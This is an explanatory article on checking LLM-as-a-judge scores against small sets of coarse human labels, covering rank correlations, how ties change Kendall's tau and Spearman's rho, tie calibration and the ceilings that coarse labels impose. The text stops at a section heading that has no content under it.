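# What small-sample rank correlations with coarse human labels can and cannot show

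## How an automatic judge is checked against human labels

An automatic judge is a program, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores an AI model's outputs in place of a person. Using an LLM this way is called "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer gives the judge a question, a model's answer and written criteria, and the judge returns a score, such as a number from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. To check whether these scores can replace human ratings, developers have people rate a small set of the same answers. They then compute a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two sets of scores put the answers in the same order.

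Developers use automatic judges mainly because human rating is slow. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, tested how well 20 language models fill in missing sentences in stories. Their human annotators spent about eight minutes on each completion, so one person would need roughly 1,200 hours to rate a single model's answers to all 9,142 problems in the benchmark. The team used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, as the judge and had humans rate a random 300 completions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond to users who disagree with them, also cites the slowness of human rating as the reason for using a judge on its full data and an expert on 320 responses. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, attributes their wide adoption to demonstrated correlations with human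 judgement, but adds that researchers dispute how strong those correlations are and how to compute them.

### From ratings to one number

The check starts with a validation set, a sample of outputs that both the judge and people score. People rate these outputs, ideally using the judge's criteria and without seeing its scores. If several people rate each output, the developer has to combine their ratings. Averaging is common, but *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political stance in model outputs, took the median of three annotators' ratings, and *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) used a consensus label from two annotators.

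*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a study of rhetorical style in language models, shows the procedure on a typical scale. Fifteen paid raters scored the quality of analogies in 90 texts. They used the same rubric as the judge and did not know which experimental condition had produced each text. They completed 1,318 of 1,350 possible ratings. The researchers averaged these into one human score per text, because counting every rating as a separate observation would have made the sample look larger than it was. The correlation between the 90 averages and the judge's scores was 0.663 (p < 0.0001).

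### Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ

The correlation in that study is Spearman's ρ (rho), which most such checks use. It is calculated from ranks, meaning each item's position when the items are sorted by score. It can be computed by hand for a made-up set of five answers with no ties, meaning that no rater gives two answers the same score.

| Answer | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank | Difference d | d² |
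|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 71 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 7.5 | 88 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6.0 | 64 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4.5 | 35 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 52 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, r, computed on the two columns of ranks. For r, one takes each item's distance from the average in both columns, multiplies the two distances, and adds up the products. One then divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. The average rank here is 3. The human distances are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the judge's are −1, −2, 0, 2, 1, so the products add up to 8. Each column's squared distances add up to 10, which gives ρ = 8/10 = 0.8. Without ties a shortcut gives the same answer, where n is the number of items:

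ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

On the raw scores, r is only 0.68. It differs from ρ because ranks discard the distances between scores. A judge that gave every answer ten points less, or compressed its scores into a narrow range, would have the same ρ as long as the order of the scores didn't change.

Kendall's τ (tau) starts from pairs of items. Five answers form ten pairs. The judge and the human raters order eight of them the same way and disagree on two, A with B and D with E. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

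τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

This has a direct reading that ρ lacks. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, here 80%.

The two statistics also weight errors differently. Suppose the judge had put C first and left the other four answers in the human order. It would again have got two pairs wrong, so τ would stay at 0.6. But C would have moved two places, and squaring the rank differences gives longer moves more weight, so Σd² would rise to 6 and ρ would fall to 0.7. On most real data τ is closer to zero than ρ, so a τ of 0.6 usually indicates closer agreement with the human ranking than a ρ of 0.6.

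The p-value that accompanies a correlation measures only how often chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero if the judge's scores were unrelated to the human ones. A judge can rank five answers in 120 ways. Eight of those orders give ρ of 0.8 or more and another eight give −0.8 or less, so the p-value for a ρ of 0.8 is 16/120, or about 0.13. With 100 answers, the same ρ would have a p-value very close to zero.

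### What published validations look like

Practice varies widely, including in what counts as an item. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers rated ten AI-written business decisions on four criteria each. The overall correlation treats these ratings as 40 observations, although they cover only ten decisions. The correlations for single criteria use ten points each and range from 0.530 to 0.915. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, reports its own sample inconsistently, with 50 reports and four experts in the main text but 30 samples and two experts in the appendix.

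The choice of statistic depends partly on the scale of the labels. Ozturk Birim and colleagues prefer rank correlations to indices of agreement because those indices assume that raters share a common calibration, and a machine and a panel of managers do not. Their judge gave lower scores than the managers, averaging 3.53 out of 5 against 4.58. When the labels are a few categories, researchers more often report Cohen's κ (kappa), which measures agreement beyond chance. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used it for a two-way label of whether a model mainly tried to solve a mathematical problem or concluded that no solution exists.

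In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) used κ for a three-way label. Their judge marked whether a model held its position under philosophical argument (0), partly gave way (1) or gave way fully (2). A human annotator and the judge chose the same label for 94 of 152 responses, or 61.8%. Given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed on 38.5% by chance, so κ = (0.618 − 0.385)/(1 − 0.385) = 0.38. This unweighted κ ignores the order of the labels, so it counts a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. Only four of the 58 disagreements were a 0 against a 2, and a rank correlation would have given the judge credit for that.

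Studies also differ in who does the rating. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in model answers, each output got three ratings from a pool of five people, including four of the study's authors. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) validated a judge that scores how well a model expresses a requested trait. They report the number of samples but not the number of raters.

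| Study | Items | Human scale | Raters | Judge against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 30 or 50 | percentage scores | 2 or 4 experts | r, ρ and pairwise agreement |
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 40 (10 decisions × 4 criteria) | 1–5 | 16 managers | ρ = 0.715, τ = 0.606 |
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | 90 | the judge's rubric | 15 paid raters | ρ = 0.663 |
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | 100 | two categories | 2 authors | κ = 0.94 |
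| Au and Noronha | 152 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, plus a second on 30 items | κ = 0.38 |
| *Beyond Third-Person Audits* | 198 | 1–5 | 3 per item | ρ = 0.557 and 0.423 (two criteria) |
| Hossain and colleagues | 300 | 1–5 | 2 researchers | ρ = 0.601 and 0.564 (one per rater) |
| Xu and colleagues | 432 | 0–4 | not stated | ρ = 0.86 |

Most of the validations here use between 40 and a few hundred items, though much larger checks exist. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges on 1,994 samples with three annotators each. The last column of the table cannot be used to rank the judges, because a ρ against the average of 16 managers and a ρ against one researcher measure different things, as do correlations on easy and hard material.

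Many researchers report how well people agree with one another, so that readers can compare the judge against that level. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge's κ on 135 submissions was between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the criterion, and on each criterion it was within the range for pairs of human experts. This comparison can make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* points out that researchers often correlate the judge with an average of several people, which smooths out individual noise, but correlate people with each other individually.

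### Single outputs and whole models

All the coefficients in the table are item-level correlations, which compare scores of individual outputs. For a system-level correlation, the developer averages the human scores and the judge's scores separately for each model, then correlates the two lists of averages. The sample size is then the number of models, no matter how many outputs go into each average.

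Hossain and colleagues report an item-level ρ of about 0.6 between judge and annotators. They also use a system-level τ across their 20 models to compare the judge's ratings with older automatic metrics, such as counts of words shared with a reference text. With few models, a system-level correlation can change only in large steps. Xie and colleagues had other judges re-rank six models that GPT-5.1 had already ranked. One judge swapped a single neighbouring pair, which by the formula above gives ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943, the highest value below 1 that is possible with six models. Because this compares one judge with another, it doesn't show whether people would rank the models the same way.

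The ranking of systems can be stable even when a judge's scores for single cases agree only weakly with human labels. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three experimental settings on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All three human annotators ranked the settings in the same order, and the ranking was also stable across LLM judges. But each judge's scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with the human consensus, with ρ between 0.16 and 0.33. Averaging over many cases can cancel errors that obscure comparisons of single cases, but not an error that always favours the same model.

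### A running example

The calculations below use a made-up validation set of 100 answers, of which people have labelled 50 poor, 30 fair and 20 good. These labels are coarse, meaning that they come from a scale with few ordered levels. The judge gives fine-grained scores with almost no ties. Spearman's ρ between the labels and the scores is 0.45, and the usual test gives a p-value of about 3 in a million. The correlation is realistic, close to the 0.423 that *Beyond Third-Person Audits* found for helpfulness. Because so many answers share a label, the definitions above must be extended to handle ties by giving tied answers the average of their ranks.

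A developer with this result might want to use the judge in three ways.

One use of a judge's scores is to rank models and choose between them. For example, Hossain and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 4.02 out of 5, higher than the far larger LLaMA-3.3-70B at 3.71. That conclusion depends on whether the judge's averages differ between models as human averages would. An item-level correlation over a mixed pool of outputs does not test this. Xie and colleagues suspect that judges give higher scores to models from their own family, and such a bias could reverse a close ranking while barely changing ρ. The relevant evidence is human ratings of outputs from each model being compared.

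The developer might instead want to use the 100 human labels and the judge's scores to estimate what share of 10,000 unrated answers people would call good. The correlation matters more directly here, since a judge that predicts individual labels well reduces the uncertainty of the estimate. But the developer also has to correct for the judge's average error, so the 100 labelled answers should be a random sample of the same pool. A set chosen for balance needs reweighting first. Au and Noronha, for example, stratified their 152 items by outcome to include both positive and negative cases, which suits a test of agreement but does not preserve the natural proportions of the two.

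Training a model on the judge's scores requires the most checking, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including answers unlike any of the 100 that people labelled. A correlation measured before training describes only the old outputs. The developer therefore needs to collect human ratings of the model's new answers during training to see whether quality still rises with the score.

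## How ties change a rank correlation

The 100 answers in the running example form 4,950 pairs, and 1,850 of these (37%) are tied, meaning both answers have the same human label. The formulas above, worked out for five untied answers, don't account for ties. Statisticians handle ties in several ways, and the choice affects the size of a correlation and sometimes which of two judges looks better.

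### Five kinds of pairs

Each pair of answers falls into one of five groups:

- C (concordant): the judge and the people put the two answers in the same order.
- D (discordant): they put them in opposite orders.
- H: the two answers tie for the people only.
- J: the two answers tie for the judge only.
- B: the two answers tie for both.

With n answers there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the five counts add up to N. All the common versions of Kendall's τ have C − D as the numerator but use different denominators.

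*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares these versions on six items with the human labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Judge 1 scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1. It reproduces all six human ties and orders eight of the other nine pairs correctly, reversing only the last two items (C = 8, D = 1, B = 6). Judge 2 scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It orders all nine of those pairs correctly but separates the four items that people tied (C = 9, H = 6). If the tied items really are equal, Judge 1 gets one pair wrong and Judge 2 gets six wrong.

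| Statistic | Formula | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-a | (C − D) / N | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ-c | 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's γ (gamma) | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | (C + B) / N | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r on average ranks | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In τ-c, k is the number of distinct human labels or the number of distinct judge scores, whichever is smaller. The formula for τ-c in *Ties Matter* lacks the usual factor of 2, so it gives values half as large as those here.

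τ-a divides by all pairs, so with tied labels even a faultless judge stays below 1. τ-b divides by the geometric mean of two numbers: the pairs that people did not tie and the pairs that the judge did not tie. For Judge 2 this is √(9 × 15), or 11.6, and the result is almost level with Judge 1. γ leaves out every tied pair, so Judge 2 gets a perfect 1, the same as a judge that copied the human labels. Pairwise accuracy is the only one of the six with a wide gap in favour of Judge 1.

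"Kendall's τ" without a letter is therefore ambiguous. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models for online mental health services with ratings of good, fair and poor, gives the formula for τ-a and applies it to complete rankings of eleven models. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for τ-b. Suppose that the judge in the running example orders 2,249 of the 3,100 pairs with different labels correctly and 851 incorrectly, which is consistent with ρ = 0.45. A developer could truthfully report a Kendall's τ of 0.28 (τ-a), 0.36 (τ-b) or 0.42 (τ-c).

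### Spearman's ρ with average ranks

In the running example, the 50 poor answers take up the lowest ranks, 1 to 50, so for ρ each gets the average of those ranks, 25.5. Each fair answer gets 65.5 and each good one 90.5. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges that favour their own outputs, uses this tie-corrected ρ because its human ratings were ordinal, meaning the categories have an order but no fixed distances between them.

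The shortcut formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), fails when there are ties. It relies on the squared distances from the average rank in each column adding up to n(n² − 1)/12, which happens only if every rank from 1 to n occurs once. A group of t tied items lowers that sum by t(t² − 1)/12. The sum is 83,325 for 100 untied scores but 70,000 for 100 labels split 50/30/20. In the running example, the shortcut gives 0.49, but the true ρ is 0.45.

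The error can be much larger. If a judge gave all 100 answers the same score, its ρ would be undefined because its ranks would not vary, but the shortcut would give 0.58. Gao and colleagues define ρ with the shortcut, although many of their datasets contain frequent ties. Standard software such as SciPy calculates ρ from average ranks, so a paper's numbers may not have been computed with the formula it prints.

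### Undefined correlations and rounded scores

Ties are common when outputs are good or the rating scale has few points. Deutsch and colleagues used data from the 2022 competition for automatic translation metrics at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), where expert raters marked the errors in each translation and those errors determined its score. Among pairs of translations of the same sentence, 53% had equal human scores for English to German, 44% for English to Russian and 42% for Chinese to English. In most of the tied pairs, neither translation had any errors. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024), people rated answers from 1 to 3, and an average of 56% of pairs were tied.

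Automatic scores vary far more in how often they tie. On the English–German data, Metric-X, which predicts a decimal score, tied 0.7% of pairs, while a GPT-4 judge tied 70%.

If all the human labels in a group are equal, or all the judge's scores are, then ρ, τ-b and γ are undefined because their formulas divide by zero. This is unlikely for one correlation over 100 mixed answers, but it happens often when researchers compute a correlation for each question and average the results, as WMT did with roughly 15 translations of each sentence. In practice, the undefined cases dropped out of the average.

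Deutsch and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this. They rounded Metric-X's scores into a few bins of equal width, so translations of similar quality often received the same score. For many of the sentences on which Metric-X had performed poorly, all the scores became equal, which left the correlation undefined. The average τ-b over the remaining sentences rose sharply, although rounding had only removed information.

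The problem also distorted a real comparison between Metric-X and MaTESe, a metric that ties 72% of pairs. On the 773 sentences included in MaTESe's average, Metric-X had the higher average τ-b, 0.296 against 0.281. But Metric-X's own average covered 1,133 sentences and was only 0.270, which made MaTESe look better. Replacing undefined values with zero would also be unfair, because it would penalize a metric for tying translations that people had also tied. Pairwise accuracy avoids the problem because it always has a value.

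Rounding changes the statistics even when no group drops out. Suppose the developer in the running example sorts the judge's scores into three levels, with 50 answers low, 30 middle and 20 high:

| Human label | Judge: low | Judge: middle | Judge: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 34 | 12 | 4 | 50 |
| Fair | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Good | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

The same judge then gets these results before and after rounding:

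| Judge's scores | ρ | τ-a | τ-b | τ-c | γ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Three levels | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Rounding lowers ρ, τ-a and τ-c and raises the other three. γ rises most because it leaves out tied pairs, and rounding creates ties mainly among close pairs, which the judge gets wrong more often than distant ones.

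### Tie calibration

Pairwise accuracy puts a judge with fine-grained scores at a disadvantage, because such a judge almost never predicts a tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore combine it with tie calibration, which treats two outputs as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold, ε. The procedure tries every difference that occurs between two scores as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

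In the six-item example, Judge 2's scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so setting ε = 1.5 turns all five neighbouring pairs into ties. Three of these pairs are also ties in the human labels, so the judge gains three correct pairs. The human labels differ for the other two, so it loses two. Its accuracy rises from 9/15 to 10/15.

WMT has since adopted calibrated pairwise accuracy, using it for single translations in its 2023 and 2024 competitions. *TASER* (2025), a paper on a translation metric, does the same.

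Calibration changed the ranking of metrics considerably. On the English–German data, the GPT-4 judge ranked first of 18 under τ-b but sixth under calibrated accuracy, while Metric-X moved from fourth to first. The accuracies were close together. Metric-X scored 0.605, and a dummy metric that tied every pair scored 0.534 because people had tied 53.4% of pairs. An accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of human ties. In the running example, people tied 37% of pairs, so a judge that tied everything would score 0.37.

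The method is also limited by its assumption that a given difference in score means the same at every point on the scale. Its ties do not produce a consistent ranking either. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1.5, the first two tie and the last two tie, but the first and last do not.

A threshold tuned on only 100 answers will probably overfit somewhat. Calibrated accuracy cannot be lower than uncalibrated accuracy on those answers, so it is biased upward. The bias is likely to be modest because only one number is tuned. But each answer belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so changing one human label can move the accuracy by up to two percentage points. A gain of that size from calibration is weak evidence that the threshold reflects anything real.

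The threshold is less certain than the accuracy, because quite different thresholds can give the same accuracy. For Judge 2, any ε above 1 and up to 3 gives 10/15. Even thresholds from much larger datasets do not always transfer. Deutsch and colleagues tuned ε for BLEURT-20, another translation metric, on WMT's 2021 data and applied it to the 2022 data, and vice versa. For English–German, accuracy changed by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer. They attribute this to the difference in the share of human ties, which was 23% in one year and 41% in the other.

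Tuning the threshold can also raise the accuracy of a judge that scores at random. In the running example, such a judge would have an expected accuracy of 31%, and a threshold wide enough to tie every pair would raise that to 37%. Doostmohammadi and colleagues faced this risk with small groups. In one of their tasks, people had given every answer the lowest rating, so a threshold tuned on that task alone could have covered the judge's entire range of scores. They instead set one threshold per judge across all tasks.

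The result also depends on what the developer tunes the score thresholds for. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of programs that check factual accuracy, tuned thresholds on one AI system's outputs and applied them to five others. Estimates of the other systems' error rates improved when the thresholds were chosen to remove bias, but got worse when they were chosen to maximize classification accuracy.

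A developer with 100 answers can check for overfitting by tuning ε on half of them, measuring accuracy on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The developer has to split the answers rather than the pairs, because pairs that share an answer are not independent.

### Whether a predicted tie deserves credit

Pairwise accuracy treats a human tie as a result the judge should reproduce. Deutsch and colleagues defend this for their translation data, where experts had counted errors and most ties were between two error-free translations. A metric that scores one of these above the other is wrong. Leaving such pairs out would also discard about half of the evidence for comparing metrics.

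The argument is weaker for a label such as "fair". One fair answer may be nearly good and another nearly poor. If a judge orders them correctly, it adds information the scale could not record, but pairwise accuracy counts the pair as an error. Gao and colleagues make this objection for ratings from 1 to 5. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Russian-language models, deliberately uses a coarse scale of 0, 1 and 2 because raters interpret three values more consistently. It captures finer distinctions by rating each answer on many separate criteria, so two answers with a 1 on the same criterion need not be equally good.

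The length of the scale only partly explains ties, as data from Gao and colleagues show. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, three people rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the average of their ratings can take 13 values. For coherence, 10% of the scores tied, but for consistency with the article, 67% did. Raters used the same scale for both, but they gave most summaries close to the top mark for consistency. Those summaries may be equally consistent, or the scale may not go high enough to separate them.

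The developer can test whether tied answers differ in quality by showing raters a random sample of tied pairs side by side and asking which answer is better. If different raters keep choosing the same answer, the scale was too coarse to record the difference. Without such a test, it is safer to report accuracy on the pairs with different labels alongside the overall figure. In the running example, the judge orders 73% of those pairs correctly, against 45% of all pairs. *PEAR* (2026), which presents another translation metric, gives both kinds of figure, with calibrated accuracy in its main comparison and accuracy on untied pairs when the rival metric cannot predict ties.

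### Breaking ties at random

Some researchers remove a judge's ties by putting tied outputs in random order. On average, half of the pairs that only the judge had tied become concordant and half discordant, so C − D stays the same. But τ-b falls because its denominator increases with the number of pairs the judge orders. In the running example with three-level judge scores, τ-b would drop from 0.37 to about 0.30 and pairwise accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.43. The exact values would vary with the random order.

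With other formulas, breaking ties at random inflates the score. In seven competitions between 2010 and 2020, WMT used a version of τ that counts a judge's tie as an error whenever people saw a difference: (C − D − J)/(C + D + J). When Deutsch and colleagues broke ties at random under this formula, MaTESe's score rose from −0.459 to about 0.15, and a GPT-3.5 judge's score rose from −0.344 to about the same level. COMET-22, which produces few ties, gained only about 0.005.

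In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) validated three judges of AI-generated images against human rankings, breaking ties in the judges' scores at random. Five people each ranked the outputs of eight models for 200 prompts. The researchers merged these into consensus rankings and computed τ-b between them and the judges' rankings. The correlation was 0.117 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.045 for Qwen2.5-VL.

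Random tie-breaking probably accounts for only part of this weakness. If the human ranking has no ties and the judge ties a share t of the pairs, breaking those ties at random multiplies τ-b by √(1 − t) on average. If GPT-4o had tied half of the pairs, its τ-b without random tie-breaking would have been about 0.17. To reach 0.4 without it, GPT-4o would have had to tie more than 90% of the pairs.

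A judge can also break ties with extra information. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which ten teams built judges for long research reports. One team used a second set of scores and pairwise comparisons only to separate reports that its main judge had tied. Another scored each report on about twenty criteria and combined the results, which left no ties, and it came first on readability. Adding information changes what the judge measures, so the developer has to validate the combined score rather than the original one.

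### Comparisons of coefficients

Gao and colleagues compared Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and τ-b using 32 automatic metrics on 30 sets of human ratings. They tested how well each coefficient separates better metrics from worse ones, and how similarly it ranks the metrics on two random halves of the data. When they pooled all outputs, r did best on both tests, followed by ρ and τ-b, but the differences were small. The average agreement between the two halves was 0.774 for r, 0.770 for ρ and 0.753 for τ-b. Averaging the scores by system before correlating made a much larger difference, lowering agreement for τ-b to 0.486.

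They also made the scores of LLM judges finer by averaging up to ten answers from the same judge. They expected this to raise correlations with human ratings. It raised r and ρ, except at system level, but τ-b hardly changed, which they regard as a weakness. τ-b may have hardly changed because its denominator shrinks when the judge ties more pairs. In the running example, rounding to three levels lowers ρ from 0.45 to 0.41 but leaves τ-b almost unchanged.

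These tests measure stability, but a stable coefficient can still rank a worse metric above a better one. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined two dummy metrics that give every translation of a sentence the same score, and so cannot distinguish good translations of the same sentence from bad ones. The dummies ranked 13th and 15th of 26 by pooled Pearson correlation, which performed best for Gao and colleagues. They scored well because some sentences are harder to translate than others.

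Dilanni and Deutsch also criticise calibrated pairwise accuracy, which Deutsch had helped to introduce, because it treats a trivial difference in quality like a large one. For every pair of translations of the same sentence, they instead take the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then compute Pearson's r between these differences across all sentences. To compare the two measures, they evaluated two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, the two rounds ranked fifth and eighth under calibrated accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but first and second under the new measure.

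That is a good argument for the new measure when the distances between human scores are meaningful, as they are for error-based translation scores. With labels of poor, fair and good, the developer would have to decide how the gap between fair and good compares with the gap between poor and fair. The new measure is also more sensitive to a single extreme score.

The results of Chen and colleagues show how much ties alone can matter when labels are coarse. They report ρ, τ-b and pairwise accuracy without calibration for every judge, and the three usually agree on which judges are better. On readability, however, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher τ-b than the judge from the team kucs17 (0.322 against 0.277) but a far lower accuracy (0.442 against 0.635). Without ties, accuracy would equal (1 + τ)/2, which is 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.64 for kucs17. The kucs17 judge's accuracy is almost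 exactly that value, so ties can have had little effect on its result. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy is far below its no-ties value, so it must have tied many reports that people had rated differently.

### What to report

A reader can compute every statistic in this section, as well as Cohen's κ, from a cross-table of human labels against judge scores like the one for the three-level judge above. To find C, the reader multiplies each cell by the sum of the cells both below it and to its right, then adds the products. The 34 poor answers with a low score contribute 34 × (10 + 8 + 8 + 8) = 1,156, and the whole table gives C = 1,620. The same method with the cells below and to the left gives D = 464. Pairs within a single cell are tied on both label and score, and they give B = 834. Pairs in the same row but different columns give H = 1,016, and pairs in the same column but different rows give J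 = 1,016.

If a judge gives fine-grained scores, the table would need a column for almost every answer, so it is easier to publish the list of 100 labels and scores. If the developer averaged correlations over questions, the list also needs to show which question each answer belongs to, because that average can't be computed from a pooled table. The developer should also state which version of τ the report uses, how many groups were left out because their correlation was undefined, and the value of any tie threshold and the data used to set it.

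## Why a faultless judge would still score below 1

Suppose the judge in the running example scored every good answer above every fair one and every fair answer above every poor one. Its ρ would still be only 0.92 and its τ-b 0.79, because people sorted the 100 answers into three groups while the judge gave 100 different scores, so the two rankings cannot match exactly. Raters also disagree with one another, which further lowers the ceiling, the highest correlation a judge can reach. A developer who gets 0.45 needs to know the ceiling to tell how bad that result is.

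### The ceiling from coarse labels

The ceiling for ρ depends on how much variance the human ranks lose when tied answers share an average rank. In a large sample with ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the judge's ranks are spread evenly, so their variance is 1/12. If people gave a label to a share p of the answers, those answers cover a stretch of length p and all get its middle rank. Without the tie, their ranks would have a variance of p²/12 around that middle. Since they make up a share p of the answers, the tie removes p³/12 from the total variance. The variance of the human ranks is therefore (1 − Σp³)/12, where the sum is over all the labels.

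If the judge is faultless, its average rank within each label equals the label's own rank. The covariance of the two sets of ranks is then the same as the variance of the human ranks, which gives

highest ρ = var(human) / √(var(human) × var(judge)) = √(1 − Σp³)

The ceiling for τ-b is simpler. A faultless judge has no discordant pairs, so C − D is the number of pairs with different labels, a share 1 − Σp² of all pairs. People left that same share of pairs untied and the judge left all of them untied, so the formula for τ-b gives

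highest τ-b = (1 − Σp²) / √((1 − Σp²) × 1) = √(1 − Σp²)

| Shares of the labels | Highest ρ | Highest τ-b | ρ of 0.45 as a share of the highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal | 0.98 | 0.89 | 46% |
| Three equal | 0.94 | 0.82 | 48% |
| 50/30/20 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 49% |
| 50/50 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 52% |
| 80/15/5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 65% |
| 90/10 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 87% |

Uneven label shares lower the highest possible ρ more than a short scale does. Going from five equally common labels to two lowers it from 0.98 to 0.87, while going from a 50/50 split between two labels to 90/10 lowers it from 0.87 to 0.52.

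With two labels, ρ can be converted into A, the probability that the judge scores a random answer from the better group above a random answer from the worse group. If the two labels have shares p and q, then ρ = √(3pq) × (2A − 1). A ρ of 0.45 means that A is 76% when the labels are split 50/50 and 93% when they are split 90/10, so two judges with the same reported ρ can differ widely in how often they order a pair correctly.

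These ceilings hold only for a judge that never gives two answers the same score. A judge that returned the words poor, fair and good could reach a ρ of 1. Comparing the two therefore slightly favours the coarse judge, although fine-grained scores usually make up for this by carrying more information.

### Estimating the correlation behind the labels

Another approach estimates what the correlation would have been if people had not rounded their opinions. It assumes that raters judge quality on a continuous scale, which statisticians call a latent variable, and divide it into labels at fixed thresholds. In the running example, 50% of answers are poor and 80% are poor or fair. If quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the thresholds are at 0 and 0.84. The developer then finds the correlation between latent quality and the judge's scores that makes the observed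 data most likely. This is called a polyserial correlation if only the human labels are coarse, and a polychoric correlation if the judge's scores are coarse too.

In the running example, the polyserial correlation is about 0.52. Rounding the judge's scores to three levels gives a polychoric correlation of about 0.51, so rounding changes the latent correlation less than it changes ρ. A latent correlation hardly depends on the number of levels, so it is easier to compare between datasets with different labels.

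To do this, it makes the strong assumption that quality and judge score are jointly normal. A table of two labels against two judge levels cannot test that assumption, because the table has three free proportions and the model has three parameters (two thresholds and a correlation). With a three-by-three table, there are eight free proportions and five parameters, so some testing is possible, but 100 answers will reveal only gross failures. The assumption fails if, say, most answers are about equally good and a few are disastrous. And if the label records whether an answer is factually correct, there may be no continuous quality behind it.

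Small samples cause a further problem when some cells of the table are nearly empty. Suppose people rate 10 of 100 answers good, and a judge that only says "good" or "not good" calls five of those ten good and the other 95 answers not good. The latent correlation is then exactly 1, even though the judge missed half of the good answers. If people had rated one of those five answers as not good, it would be about 0.88. Some software adds half an answer to an empty cell to avoid the value of 1, but the estimate then depends on that choice. Even with the well-filled three-by-three table in the running example, the polychoric correlation has a standard error of about 0.10.

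### Whether a different rating scale helps

A developer could also try to raise the ceiling by giving raters a finer scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, and each person rated every item on all three scales. The study compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation (ICC). Unlike ρ, this version of the ICC also falls when one side gives consistently higher scores than the other.

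Li and colleagues found the best agreement on the 0–5 scale, with an ICC of 0.853, against 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. They let raters use fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. Because they varied the range of the scale without limiting the number of possible scores, their result is little evidence about coarse labels or ties.

The advantage of 0–5 is also small and uneven. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, 0–100 did best (0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best (0.570 against 0.517). With 25 items per benchmark, chance could easily produce differences like these. GPT-4o, the judge closest to the human ratings, had nearly the same ICC with 0–5 (0.816) as with 0–100 (0.810). Results varied far more between benchmarks than between scales, so a developer would probably gain more from testing the judge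 on the actual task than from choosing a scale.

### How disagreement between raters lowers the correlation

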